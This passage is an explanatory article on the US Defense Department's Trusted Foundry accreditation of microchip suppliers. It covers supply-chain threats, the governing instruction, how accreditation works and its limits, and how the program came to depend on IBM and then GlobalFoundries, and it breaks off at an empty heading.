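# Trusted Foundry accreditation and the assurance of US defense microchips

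## Why the Pentagon began accrediting chip suppliers

The US Department of Defense (DoD, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025) uses the Trusted Foundry program to buy custom microchips from companies it has vetted. The program began in 2004 as a contract to use one company's factory and grew into a system for accrediting firms that design, make, package or test chips. DoD calls an accredited company a "trusted supplier". The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) grants the accreditation. According to its web page *Trusted Supplier Program*, trust comes from assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. The accreditation therefore applies to the company and is not a test result for any particular chip.

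The program exists for custom chips, also called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which have a single use, such as processing the signals of one model of radar. A foundry, or fab, is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The path of one such radar chip from first idea to the field illustrates what DoD feared.

### One chip from requirements to use

DoD rarely orders chips itself. In the Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a task force of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense found that subsystem designers usually choose the individual chips, and that even a weapon's main contractor knows little about where they come from.

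Engineers begin designing the radar chip by listing its requirements, based on what the military wants the radar to do. An insider who edits the list can get honest colleagues to build a compromised chip. The finished chip might fail its users or carry a malicious function, so MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CAPEC catalog of attack patterns, rates this kind of attack as severe, though unlikely. Later checks would tend to miss the change because they compare the chip with the edited requirements.

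A design team then writes the chip's logic in a hardware description language. Software tools turn that code into a netlist (a list of logic gates and the connections between them) and then into a physical layout. The team usually licenses some third-party IP, which is ready-made circuit designs from other companies, and it also depends on the tool vendors' software. The chip company Rambus, summarizing guidance that the National Security Agency (NSA) released in August 2026, lists all of these as places where an adversary could get in. A hostile designer could add a hidden circuit, and anyone with access to the file server could copy the whole design.

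Verification engineers simulate the design before manufacturing. An insider at this stage does harm mostly by omission, such as leaving out the one test that would have exposed an addition to the design, or approving a file altered since the last simulation.

The finished layout goes to a mask shop, which makes the photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Mask makers work directly from the design database, so they too can alter or copy everything in it. The foundry then prints the layers onto silicon wafers. Its staff could substitute a different product. The Board also worried about small shifts in process settings or line spacing, which can drastically shorten a chip's life. A foundry can also cut off supply by retiring the process a chip depends on, so DoD's first foundry contract provided for two years' notice.

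Packaging firms cut the wafer into individual dies and seal each one in a case with electrical contacts, and test houses check whether it works. According to the Board, companies did virtually all of the packaging and most of the testing outside the United States in 2005. Someone at either stage could swap dies, keep a few for study, or pass parts that ought to fail. *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a Department of Defense report to Congress, conceded that conventional testing catches damaged markings and crude counterfeits but not flaws that someone has deliberately hidden inside the device.

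Next the contractor loads the chip's firmware, settings and any secret keys. Whoever does the loading can read the keys or substitute the firmware. The chip then enters service, which for a radar can last decades, and maintenance crews and depots handle it and its replacements. The Board noted that intelligence services look for access throughout a device's life, not only at the start. Spare parts are one route. *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, includes an estimate that more than half of the Air Force's maintenance parts come from the grey market, outside the manufacturers' authorized channels.

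NSA's 2026 catalog of threats to custom chips lists 18 categories of possible compromise, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. The original program was much narrower. As the Board described the chain in 2005, the program was meant to protect the fabrication steps under the foundry's control and the transmission of design files to the foundry, but not most of the design work.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

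DoD groups these harms under three security properties. Integrity means that a chip does what it should and nothing else. The radar chip loses integrity if a hidden circuit blanks the display when it receives a certain signal. Confidentiality means that nobody unauthorized learns the design. An encryption chip loses confidentiality when a mask-shop employee copies the layout, even though every chip made from that layout still works correctly.

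Availability means having a working chip when it is needed. In September 1999, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake shut every factory in Hsinchu, the center of Taiwan's chipmaking, and the plants took weeks to restart. A missile builder waiting for a guidance chip from Hsinchu would have had nothing to install, even if the factory was trustworthy.

### Why the worry came to a head in 2003

In the decade before the program, DoD got its classified chips mainly from dedicated plants such as those of NSA and Sandia National Laboratories, and enough American firms could make the less sensitive parts. Both sources were failing. NSA's plant had fallen behind current technology, and the Board reported that keeping it near the state of the art would cost too much. Sandia could not supply the variety and volume that DoD wanted. A new leading-edge commercial fab cost close to $3 billion.

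Meanwhile, the commercial industry was moving to East Asia. Senator Joseph Lieberman (2003), in *The National Security Aspects of the Global Migration of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry*, warned that the United States would lose reliable access to advanced chips from trusted sources. The white paper, which he placed in the Congressional Record that June, cited an industry forecast that in 2005 the United States would have about 20 percent of the world's capacity in factories using 300 mm wafers, then the most modern kind, and Asia would have 65 percent. Lieberman blamed government policy as much as the market. China, for example, charged a 17 percent value-added tax on American chips and rebated most of it on Chinese ones. He wrote that informed people in the intelligence agencies did not regard chips from China, Taiwan or Singapore as acceptable for national security.

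DoD was no longer a large customer that might keep a fab in the United States by promising it orders. The Board put DoD's share of the chip market at 1 to 2 percent, down from 7 percent in the 1970s. The estimate is rough (about $3.6 billion out of $214 billion in 2004, including the chips inside office computers), but DoD would still be a small customer if it were off by a factor of two. Custom military chips were even less attractive to manufacturers, because a set of masks for the leading process cost more than $1 million and a military design might need only a few wafers in its whole lifetime. Most of the advanced fabs left in the United States made a single type of memory or processor and could not take such work. Of all the advanced US fabs, the Board counted one that DoD could certainly use for trusted chips and at most three that it could possibly use.

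The Board flatly rejected the idea that DoD could buy chips abroad and inspect them on arrival, writing, "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication." It held that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could be relied on to find an alteration. Its support for this was fairly thin, chiefly a briefing from SEMATECH, the chipmakers' research consortium. The briefer argued that testing a chip for every hidden behavior was probably computationally intractable, and that imaging would have to resolve nanometer-scale features through the package. By 2014 DoD could report that the most advanced forms of physical analysis were useful for detecting malicious functions, though they were slow and required considerable skill. Still, the Board's claim is the clearest statement of the logic of accreditation, which is that if inspection cannot establish that a finished chip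 is sound, the buyer has to vet the people who make it.

One member of the task force dissented from its recommendations on the wider chip industry. The member called the industry "healthy, robust and very profitable" and said it didn't need extraordinary support from DoD, but agreed that DoD needed a trusted foundry.

### The founding memos and the program with NSA

On October 10, 2003, Paul Wolfowitz, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the founding policy document, a memo titled "Defense Trusted Integrated Circuit Strategy". He called on DoD to identify which facilities could qualify as trusted sources of custom chips and what products they could make, find near-term solutions, develop ways of assuring a chip's integrity, and preserve a healthy domestic industry. In three memos on January 27, 2004, the under secretary in charge of acquisition gave interim guidance on custom chips,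 encouraged companies to take part, and expanded the Trusted Foundry program.

These led to a pilot program with NSA. According to the National Academies, DoD and NSA set up the Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) in 2004, and it signed a contract with IBM for leading-edge manufacturing. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit agency, gives the same year for the program's start. The Defense Science Board cites a briefing that TAPO's chief gave on May 20, 2004, so a footnote in the proceedings of the 2016 workshop that dates TAPO to 2006 cannot be right.

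The contract was "take or pay," a type Lieberman had suggested. The government paid in advance for a fixed amount of foundry access each year and lost whatever it did not use. This was far cheaper than owning a plant. The Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2008) shows about $42 million a year for the program. At that rate, DoD would have needed about 70 years to pay for one new fab.

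Accreditation extended the pilot over the next several years. A single contract for leading-edge wafers did not cover the many military chips on older processes, which more American firms could make, or the work of design houses and packaging firms. So DMEA began to evaluate such companies one by one. In Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008), an expert at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises DoD, judged the criteria reasonably achievable for a domestic supplier. But he had told a House subcommittee that large foreign firms would not readily be able to clear their facilities and personnel.

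### The rule that still governs

The requirement to use trusted suppliers is now in DoD Instruction 5200.44, which DoD first issued in November 2012 and reissued on February 16, 2024, as *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024). It covers custom-designed, custom-manufactured chips and related services when they are for "applicable systems" or tailored for a specific military end use. DoD must buy these "from a trusted supplier using trusted processes" with DMEA accreditation. If no trusted supplier is available, the head of the DoD component (such as a military department or defense agency) must approve the purchase after considering the risks. DMEA's page still quotes an earlier version of the sentence, which states the requirement without an exception.

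The term "applicable systems" covers national security systems, any DoD system for which a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact, and other systems that a DoD component judges critical to a military or intelligence mission. DoD's examples include nuclear command and control, missile defense and protected satellite communications.

DMEA sets the criteria for accreditation, accredits suppliers and reviews each accreditation every year. TAPO, which began under NSA and is now part of DMEA, holds the foundry contracts for government users. The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a federation of DoD organizations, helps programs find and fix weaknesses in hardware and software. NSA is a member, according to its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. The office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering manages JFAC and, with DoD's chief information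 officer, oversees the instruction.

### What the rule leaves out

Custom chips made up less than 2 percent of the chips the Department of Defense (DoD) acquired, according to its 2014 report to Congress. That figure is old, and it is a poor measure of importance, since a whole weapon may depend on one custom chip. Their share of spending is probably higher. The Defense Science Board repeated an estimate of $300–400 million a year, or about a tenth of DoD's chip spending, but this is weak evidence because the analysts assumed that DoD's mix of chips resembled the world market's.

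Most of the rest are commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) parts, which manufacturers sell to anyone and design without DoD's requirements in mind. A participant in the 2016 National Academies workshop said that such parts make up the majority of the microelectronics in DoD's mission-critical systems. Under Instruction 5200.44 a critical component may be custom or commercial, and programs must assess the risk of either kind, guard against counterfeits and use intelligence about suppliers, so the participant went too far in adding that policy covered only ASICs. COTS parts do not, however, have to come from an accredited source. Such a requirement would be hard to impose, because DoD cannot get the vast majority of these products from an accredited supplier.

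Anonymity partly protects DoD. An attacker who tampers with parts at the factory cannot easily target the military if nobody there knows which units the military will receive. The Board accepted that anonymity lowers the risk but did not think it eliminates the risk. Anonymity also does not protect off-the-shelf parts with an obviously military purpose, such as chips hardened against nuclear radiation. In 2014, DoD advised programs to stay with government-evaluated suppliers for these parts.

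Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) fit the rule badly. The maker sells an FPGA blank, and the buyer configures its logic afterwards. It leaves the factory as an ordinary commercial product, but once a contractor has loaded the configuration it becomes, in DoD's words, "effectively a customized logic-bearing ASIC", with much the same value to an attacker. In 2014 companies were making commercial FPGAs offshore, and DoD advised programs with a critical FPGA to use security-cleared people and facilities to mount it on its circuit board and program it.

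## How a supplier earns accreditation, and what it proves

To become a trusted supplier, a chip company applies to DMEA, which accredits particular services at a particular site. A company that only packages chips can seek accreditation for packaging alone, and a design house does not need a fab. I-Connect007's trade column *Defense Speak Interpreted* lists nine services, while DMEA's page lists eight, leaving out mask data parsing.

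| Service | What the supplier does |
|---|---|
| Design | Turns requirements into a chip layout |
| Mask data parsing | Converts the layout into the data for each mask |
| Mask manufacturing | Makes the photomasks |
| Aggregation | Combines several designs on one wafer run |
| Foundry | Prints the circuits onto wafers |
| Post-processing | Does further work on finished wafers, such as thinning them |
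| Packaging and assembly | Cuts wafers into dies and seals them in cases |
| Test | Checks whether the chips work |
| Broker | Arranges other suppliers' services for a customer |

### Clearance, examination and award

The site needs a security clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The government's *Facility Security Clearance Process FAQs* defines the clearance as "an administrative determination" that a facility is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). In return, the company signs an agreement to follow the government's security requirements.

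Normally a government buyer or a cleared contractor has to sponsor a company for a clearance. DCSA then checks that the company has a legitimate need for classified information, according to its *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025). Under Instruction 5200.44, DCSA also grants clearances when DMEA requests them in order to accredit a chip supplier, so a supplier apparently does not have to win a classified contract first.

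The early paperwork moves fairly quickly. In a schedule from DCSA (2019), the company has a telephone interview by day 10 and uploads its legal and business documents by day 20. The agency reviews them and starts clearing key managers by about day 45. The company then receives an interim or final facility clearance.

DCSA also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. Foreign ownership does not rule a company out, and DCSA can address the risk by negotiating changes in how the company is run. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker that bought IBM's chip plants, held accreditation while its ultimate owner was in Abu Dhabi. In 2017 the accredited sites included a packaging plant in Quebec and a foundry in Sydney.

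Employees who will see classified designs need personal clearances. DCSA's *FAQs* explain that a clearance requires an investigation and a finding that access is "clearly consistent with national interests". Employees must also need the information for their jobs.

In the rest of the examination, DCSA inspects the building and its security, while DMEA audits the company's procedures. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a conference briefing for the National Defense Industrial Association, lists what a supplier needs besides clearances: a quality management system, process controls, a plan for tracking custody of the chips, internal and external audits, and configuration management. Configuration management is a record of the approved version of each file and process and of any changes. An insider who altered the radar chip's layout would have to falsify that record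 too, or leave a mismatch that an auditor could find.

A successful applicant receives a certificate. BAE Systems Electronic Systems' certificate, DMEA's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), covers design, aggregation, broker, packaging and test services, but not masks or foundry work. It took effect on January 27, 2018, and was due for renewal exactly two years later. DMEA conducts annual reviews, so at least one falls within a two-year term.

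The BAE certificate is for Category 1A, the highest grade. DMEA's program page does not set out the requirements for each category, so part of what 1A adds must be inferred. The certificate equates it with Mission Assurance Category 1, DoD's label for the systems that most need integrity and availability. Sandia National Laboratories, which holds the same category, describes it as requiring "the most stringent protection measures" and makes both classified and unclassified chips under it. By contrast, Jazz Semiconductor Trusted Foundry's Category 1B foundry process was for unclassified chips only in 2016. The main extra requirement of 1A therefore seems to be that the supplier can handle classified designs, with security-cleared staff and protected spaces at every step it performs.

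### Who holds accreditation

DMEA had accredited 83 suppliers, including 16 foundries, by September 6, 2023. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2023) gives these figures and also counts 193 accredited services. *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms* (Chen and Shen) reports the same supplier total, but "firms" is a little misleading. Chesebrough's total counts the government's codes for contractor sites, so a company with several sites appears several times. He put the number of companies at 51.

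In 2014 the Department of Defense counted 62 accredited facilities, 17 of them foundries. All of the growth since then has therefore been in other services.

An accreditation can be limited to particular services and manufacturing processes. Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, was already accredited for design when DMEA extended the accreditation to the laboratory's foundry. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia receives DoD ‘trusted foundry’ accreditation*, the extension applies to one radiation-hardened process with 0.35-micrometer features. The technology is very old by commercial standards, but Sandia prefers it for analog circuits and for chips that must survive radiation, shock and extreme temperatures. Sandia also packages and tests chips in-house, but the accreditation it announced covered only design and foundry work.

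The onsemi fab in East Fishkill, New York, is a newer and much larger operation that makes power devices and image sensors on 300 mm wafers. It earned Category 1A status in October 2024, according to I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024). It was accredited after Chesebrough's count, so there may now be 17 foundries again, if none has dropped out. GlobalFoundries held accreditation for the same plant before selling it to onsemi.

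A Minnesota fab, first accredited in 2010, also went through the accreditation process again when a new company, SkyWater, took it over in 2017, according to Defense and Munitions' *SkyWater Technology*. A new owner evidently cannot just inherit the old owner's accreditation. This makes sense if DMEA is vouching for people and procedures, but it means the sale of a fab can interrupt DoD's supply of trusted chips.

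### The trusted flow

An accredited company's chips are not automatically trusted. In a trusted flow, accredited suppliers carry out every step from design to test, and a documented chain of custody links the steps. Chesebrough defines chain of custody as documentation of how suppliers acquire, transfer, handle and dispose of materials and components. In practice, it includes logging materials and people and keeping the materials in someone's line of sight. For the radar chip, the records should account for each wafer from when the foundry starts it until its last die is in a finished chip or destroyed.

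A program can hire an accredited broker to arrange the whole flow, or deal with the individual suppliers itself. In either case, a buyer who does not ask for the trusted flow may get the ordinary commercial one, which many accredited suppliers also run. Chesebrough (2022), in *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, therefore advised programs to request the trusted flow explicitly at each stage. The program office must also put the requirement in its contract and make sure it reaches the subcontractors, because DoD policy binds DoD offices but not contractors.

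In a large commercial fab, a trusted flow is a set of extra controls on the normal process, so it does not need a separate production line, and another company may run part of it. IBM, which no longer owns the fabs, has a contract to provide security for trusted production at plants in Vermont, New York and Canada. The contract is worth up to $576 million over 10 years (Cooper, 2024, *IBM Secures $576M DMEA Contract for Semiconductor Supply Chain Support*). The work includes surveillance and control of the maintenance of secure infrastructure, according to a report on DMEA's plans for the contract (Cooper, 2023, *DMEA Eyes Trusted Foundry Access III Security Task Order Award to IBM*). At the maximum, DoD would pay about $58 million a year for this security work, on top of the price of the wafers. DMEA has also accredited IBM for security services that it provides inside another company's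 US chip plant, so the list of accredited suppliers includes a company that secures the work as well as companies that carry it out.

### What happens if one step lacks accreditation

Suppose accredited suppliers design the radar chip, make its masks and print its wafers, but the program sends the wafers to a packaging house without accreditation. The foundry ships 10 wafers with 200 dies each. An accredited packager would have to account for all 2,000. It might seal and ship 1,700, destroy 300, and keep a record of who handled them. The unaccredited packager may return 1,700 chips and say it scrapped the rest. The program then has no good way to know whether someone kept a few of the 300 to study, or whether the dies inside the 1,700 packages are the ones that left the foundry.

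Accredited testing afterwards would catch chips that fail, but probably not a substitute die with a hidden function. The foundry's records are still good evidence that the wafers were in order when they left the foundry, but not that the finished chips are.

*NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reports that a panel led by the Air Force's chief scientist judged the risk to a chip's integrity to be high at packaging and medium-low at wafer fabrication. If the panel is right, a program would protect integrity better with an accredited packager and an unaccredited foundry than with the reverse.

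Instruction 5200.44 covers services as well as chips, so the program needs approval, often called a waiver, to use this packaging house. It must first show that no trusted supplier is available. This could be difficult because DMEA has accredited many packaging suppliers, including SkyWater's Florida site, and the program would need to show that none of them can make the type of package it requires.

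The program then has to make a case about the risk. Under the instruction, DoD components request threat analyses of suppliers of critical components, and the Defense Intelligence Agency produces them. The program would set out how someone could tamper with the chips at this packaging house and how it would address that risk. It might send cleared staff along with the wafers or have a JFAC laboratory take apart a sample of the finished chips. The program records its analysis and any acceptance of risk in its program protection plan. For an Air Force radar, the final decision would belong to the Secretary of the Air Force, as component head. The Department of Defense gives the component head factors to consider, such as intelligence on the supplier and the use of testing, but no fixed standard for approval.

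Approval would not exempt a supplier from the separate rules on classified information. If the radar chip's design is classified, a packaging house without clearances is still not allowed access to it.

Relief from the rule has been hard to get. The program developing a new chip for military GPS receivers needed technology that no accredited supplier offered. According to Coleman, the Pentagon's acquisition office denied the program's requests for relief. The program responded by analyzing how it could protect the chip by other means, and the office eventually approved that approach as a pilot. Getting access to the technology, which also involved a dispute over export controls, took more than two years.

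A newer rule should make such cases easier. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) still directs components to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when they are available. It also recognizes two other ways to meet DoD's needs: evidence-based assurance (a reasoned evaluation of data about the chip) and risk-based methods that the component head approves.

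### Does accreditation assure integrity?

DMEA states that trusted sources will "prevent intentional or unintentional modification or tampering" of chips. It also promises an assured chain of custody, protection against reverse engineering, and a supply free of any reasonable threat of disruption. The Air Force panel disputed the claim about tampering. It concluded that the Trusted Foundry approach is mainly a way of keeping secrets, and that the approach "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice protects integrity.

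The panel argues that the approach relies on trusting people. It may be reasonable to assume that cleared employees have not sabotaged a chip, but Coleman describes this as impossible to prove. The official definitions of the clearances support the panel, since both kinds are decisions about who may have access to classified information. The investigation behind a personal clearance presumably makes a hostile insider less likely, but it does not involve examining chips. Even in the certificate it issues, DMEA expresses confidence in the supplier's ability to deliver trusted goods and services without making a finding about the goods themselves.

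The panel overstated its case in places. It described Trusted Foundry as concerned only with fabrication, which is true of the original foundry contract but not of the program, which accredits everything from design to test. Elsewhere in the same briefing, the panel credited trusted flows with protecting information during design and packaging too. DMEA's audits of configuration management and process controls are also somewhat relevant to integrity. The panel also praised the program's independent assessors, who work alongside the supplier and check its compliance. This is a useful form of verification, but it checks whether the supplier follows the agreed procedures and does not test the chip itself.

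Suppliers reply that prevention is itself a form of assurance. Chesebrough, an outreach contractor for DMEA, argued two months after the panel reported that accreditation puts security in place before and during fabrication, and that an accredited chain of custody "provides assurance of integrity". He spoke at an event that also featured the Trusted Supplier Steering Group, an alliance of 12 accredited companies, so the argument came from interested parties. The argument is still reasonable, because an outsider who wants to swap a die has to get past the guards and the logs, and a dishonest employee has to do it in view of colleagues. But accreditation is weaker against an employee whose job gives them a legitimate reason to touch the design or the process. Such a person could make a malicious change at their own workstation even if the custody records are complete and accurate.

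The suppliers have a stronger case on counterfeits and obsolescence, because it doesn't depend on proving that cleared employees are loyal. Weapons stay in service for 30 or 40 years, much longer than chipmakers normally keep a product on sale. When the maker stops production, a maintenance depot may have to buy from the grey market, where it can easily end up with used or fake parts. According to Chesebrough, trusted suppliers guarantee access beyond the commercial life of a product and accept orders of any size. A depot that can reorder from the original source has no reason to use the grey market. Some accredited companies also offer emulation, which means building a new chip that behaves like one no longer in production. A documented chain of custody also makes it harder for someone to sell rejected dies as good ones or make unauthorized extra copies.

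This argument is also limited because most of DoD's chips are commercial parts that accredited suppliers do not make, so accreditation does little about counterfeits among them. The guarantee of supply also depends on companies staying in the business, and the fabs in East Fishkill and Minnesota have both changed owners. NDIA's 2024 briefing went further, listing seven kinds of hardware threat that trusted suppliers "mitigate". One was the use of high-risk markets for scarce or obsolete parts, which fits the case above. Another was tampering while a contractor mounts chips on circuit boards, a step that does not appear by name among the services DMEA accredits. The briefing did not count the attacks or counterfeits that accreditation had stopped, so it is hard to tell how large the benefit is.

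The panel did not want DoD to abandon accreditation, which it considered a mature way to protect classified designs. It also thought that checks based on manufacturing data would add little in older plants with no automation. Many of the custom chips DoD buys are made on old processes, and for some of those plants accreditation may be the best assurance DoD can get.

The Department of Defense's 2025 instruction comes close to the panel's view. The department now defines accredited suppliers as "sufficiently trustworthy", based on evidence about the integrity of their people and processes. Under the instruction, when a program has to justify confidence in a particular chip, the use of an accredited supplier is one factor to consider, along with test results, the chip's security features, precautions against counterfeits, and the handling of third-party IP. This claim is more modest than the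 one on DMEA's web page and much easier to defend.

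## How the program lost its leading-edge fab

For its first decade, the program depended on IBM for its most advanced chips. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process, called a node, after a nominal size in nanometers (nm), and newer nodes pack in more transistors. In 2015 GAO counted anything at 90 nm or below as leading-edge. By August 2014 DMEA had accredited 63 suppliers besides IBM. Fifteen of them had fabs, but none could make chips at 90 nm or below. Industry officials told GAO that customers made little use of the suppliers other than IBM, mainly because those suppliers lacked the technology.

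### The IBM contract and the sale

The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) reports that IBM's first ten-year contract with DoD expired in 2013 and that a second was to run from 2014 to 2023 in one-year options. Either side could therefore leave at the end of any year. These terms fit both the ten-year contract described in the institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) and the annual contract described by GAO.

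Members of Congress learned this at an October 2015 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics in Support of U.S. National Security* (2015). Representative Jackie Speier objected that DoD had put itself in a very bad negotiating position. Kristen Baldwin, a senior DoD systems engineering official, replied that these were the terms IBM would accept and that IBM was the only bidder in an open competition.

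By then IBM had left the business. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, IBM decided in 2014 to go "fabless", meaning that it would design chips and have other companies make them. Andre Gudger, DoD's acting head of industrial base policy, told the committee he thought IBM expected to lose $750 million a year by keeping its fabs. In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer them to GlobalFoundries, which it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. If Gudger's figure is right, that was about two years of expected losses. The companies completed the transfer in July 2015.

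DoD was slow to prepare. In 2005, the Defense Science Board called for urgent action on the supply of advanced chips, but Marie Mak, the GAO director who testified, said DoD did not begin to assess the risk of relying on one supplier until IBM announced the transfer. Gudger said the official notification came in the second quarter of 2015. That was months after the public announcement. Representative Joe Wilson pointed out that the trade press had carried rumors of a sale for more than three years.

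A longer contract would have given DoD a stronger claim on whoever owned the fabs next, but it might not have kept IBM in the business. Gudger said the government had no legal tools to make a company continue at a loss.

### The foreign-ownership review

GlobalFoundries was based in the United States but belonged to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the Abu Dhabi government, so the sale raised the question of a foreign government's influence over the fabs that made DoD's most sensitive chips. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews such deals for national security risks. DoD, a CFIUS member, told Congress that confidentiality rules prevented it from confirming whether the committee had reviewed the sale. However, the subcommittee's chair had already said publicly that CFIUS had approved it, and the Potomac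 Institute for Policy Studies gives the same account.

According to the institute, GlobalFoundries formed an American subsidiary, GlobalFoundries U.S. 2, which signed a special security agreement with the government. TAPO then transferred the rest of IBM's contract to the subsidiary, so DoD could keep ordering from the same fabs in East Fishkill, New York, and Burlington, Vermont. Many of the same people still worked there.

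DoD told the House Armed Services Committee that most of the earlier security measures remained in place. An IBM unit that was not part of the sale continued to oversee security. Because of the foreign ownership, the Defense Security Service (now called DCSA) added conditions on visits, export controls and joint business ventures. The fabs first operated with an interim facility clearance and interim accreditation from DMEA.

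The review did not settle who might later own the fabs. Members of Congress asked about press reports that Chinese-controlled investors wanted a stake in GlobalFoundries. DoD answered that it was monitoring the reports, that the subsidiary had to disclose any potential foreign purchase of its cleared sites, and that DoD could object through CFIUS.

### GAO's warning

GAO's main criticism was that DoD's strategy covered integrity and confidentiality but ignored an availability risk, dependence on a single source. GAO found no near-term alternative to the former IBM fabs. Defense contractors told GAO that redesigning chips for a different supplier would take years and cost at least millions of dollars, even if such a supplier existed.

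A DoD survey found 139 programs using the former IBM fabs, of which 120 needed trusted services. Gudger told the hearing that losing access would cost more than $1 billion, but DoD's later written answers gave a rough figure in the hundreds of millions.

They also disagreed about how soon it might happen. Gudger was comfortable that DoD could get what it needed for the next few years, but Mak was not convinced that access was secure even for the next year. The written answers partly support her. The contract assured access to the technology until June 2017, with an option to extend, but required the fabs to remain trusted suppliers only until March 31, 2016. Without a new agreement, DoD could have gone more than a year with the right to buy chips but no guarantee that they would come from an accredited fab.

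In November 2015 DoD asked its components to set aside money in their 2018 to 2020 budgets for "lifetime buys", in which a program orders all the chips it expects to need before a supplier stops making them. This can work for a finished design, but it is little help to a program that is still developing its chip or that underestimates how long its weapon will stay in service.

GlobalFoundries stayed in the program and kept the contract, so the worst case did not happen. GAO had warned only that DoD's access was uncertain, which was a fair description because the contract was renewable each year.

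### Why DoD could not keep a fab of its own

Speier asked at the hearing why the government did not do whatever was necessary to keep a domestic foundry profitable. DoD's testimony and written answers contain most of the figures needed to answer that question.

| Item | DoD officials' figure, 2015 |
|---|---|
| Updating a fab to the state of the art | $5–10 billion |
| Establishing a domestic foundry for 65 to 45 nm chips | $500 million–2 billion |
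| Designing one custom chip at 10 nm | More than $300 million |
| IBM's expected loss from keeping its fabs | $750 million a year |
| Government spending on trusted suppliers' services | About $65 million a year |

Even if all of the government's spending had gone to IBM and none of it had paid for making chips, it would have covered less than a tenth of IBM's losses. A new fab would have been even harder to justify. A $5 billion fab, paid for over ten years, would have cost DoD $500 million a year, nearly eight times what it was spending. Operating costs would have been extra, and GAO put those at up to several billion dollars a year for a leading-edge fab.

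Gudger told Congress that chip technology advances roughly every two years, each time requiring billions of dollars in research and new plant. NSA's own fab had already fallen behind for this reason. DoD could have found $5 billion or $10 billion for a fab if it had wanted one badly enough, since a new aircraft carrier costs more. But a carrier serves for about 50 years, while a fab would have needed new investment with each advance to stay current.

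A leading-edge fab also needs to run around the clock, Baldwin explained, because it takes a certain amount of production to achieve a good yield (the share of chips that work). DoD's orders were far too small for that, and by 2015 its share of the chip market had fallen below 1 percent. A dedicated fab would have stood idle most of the time unless DoD found commercial customers for it and competed with the companies that had driven IBM out.

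Design cost was a separate obstacle. Brett Hamilton, the Navy's chief engineer for trusted microelectronics at its Crane, Indiana, laboratory, put it at $300 million for a leading-edge chip, a rough figure taken from a chart in a trade magazine. A phone maker that sells 50 million chips can recover that sum at $6 a chip, but a weapons program that needs 1,000 would have to pay $300,000 for each, before any manufacturing. Even free use of a leading-edge fab would not have helped such a program much. Hamilton said these costs made off-the-shelf parts very appealing to program managers, especially FPGAs, whose makers sell enough of them to afford the newest processes. Design costs were therefore pushing programs toward parts that the accreditation rule does not cover.

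DoD could afford some older technology. The lower cost estimate for a foundry at 65 to 45 nm equaled about eight years of the government's spending on trusted services. Many military chips need nothing newer, and DoD noted that moving to a smaller node can make some analog circuits perform worse. The strongest need for new nodes came from programs that process a lot of data in real time, such as radar and electronic warfare, or that must save weight and power, such as drones.

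### GlobalFoundries stops at 12 nm

GlobalFoundries had its own advanced fab in Malta, New York, which was not part of the IBM purchase. In August 2018 the company abandoned development of its next process, 7 nm, leaving 12 nm as its most advanced.

DoD could no longer expect its main trusted supplier to keep up with the industry. It did not lose any chips it was already buying, because Malta had no accreditation at the time and the trusted work went to East Fishkill and Burlington. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program*, defense users wanted trusted American fabs that could go beyond 14 nm, and a working group on trusted microelectronics had warned a year earlier that the lack of accredited fabs at advanced nodes could "precipitate a crisis for DoD". Intel and Taiwan's TSMC were still developing finer processes and had made chips for military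 and aerospace customers for years. Neither belonged to the program, though both insisted their fabs were secure.

Two months after the halt, the Potomac Institute rated the risk of losing GlobalFoundries "very high". The company had not made a profit since its founding in 2009, the trusted contract brought in less than 2 percent of its revenue, and the company could leave at any annual renewal. The institute reported that DoD had no plan for that loss and had not carried out all of the recommendations in a study it had completed in 2015.

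It compared five options: rebidding the contract, building a government fab, buying GlobalFoundries' two trusted fabs, relying on off-the-shelf parts, and "split fabrication", which it preferred. In split fabrication, a commercial foundry makes the transistors on each wafer, and a secure government plant adds the metal wiring that connects them. The foundry never receives the full design, and DoD can change foundries without giving up the secure step. The government plant would also be cheaper than a complete fab, because making the transistors requires the most advanced equipment.

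Split fabrication is better at hiding a design than at protecting its integrity. A foundry that cannot tell what a circuit does can still make small changes in processing that cause transistors to wear out early, and the Defense Science Board worried about this kind of change.

The institute's forecast was too pessimistic about GlobalFoundries, which did not leave. Once the company stopped competing for the newest nodes, it needed customers who would buy chips made on older ones for a long time. DoD was one of them, which gave the company a reason to stay beyond DoD's share of its revenue.

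### The Malta accreditation and the 2023 contract

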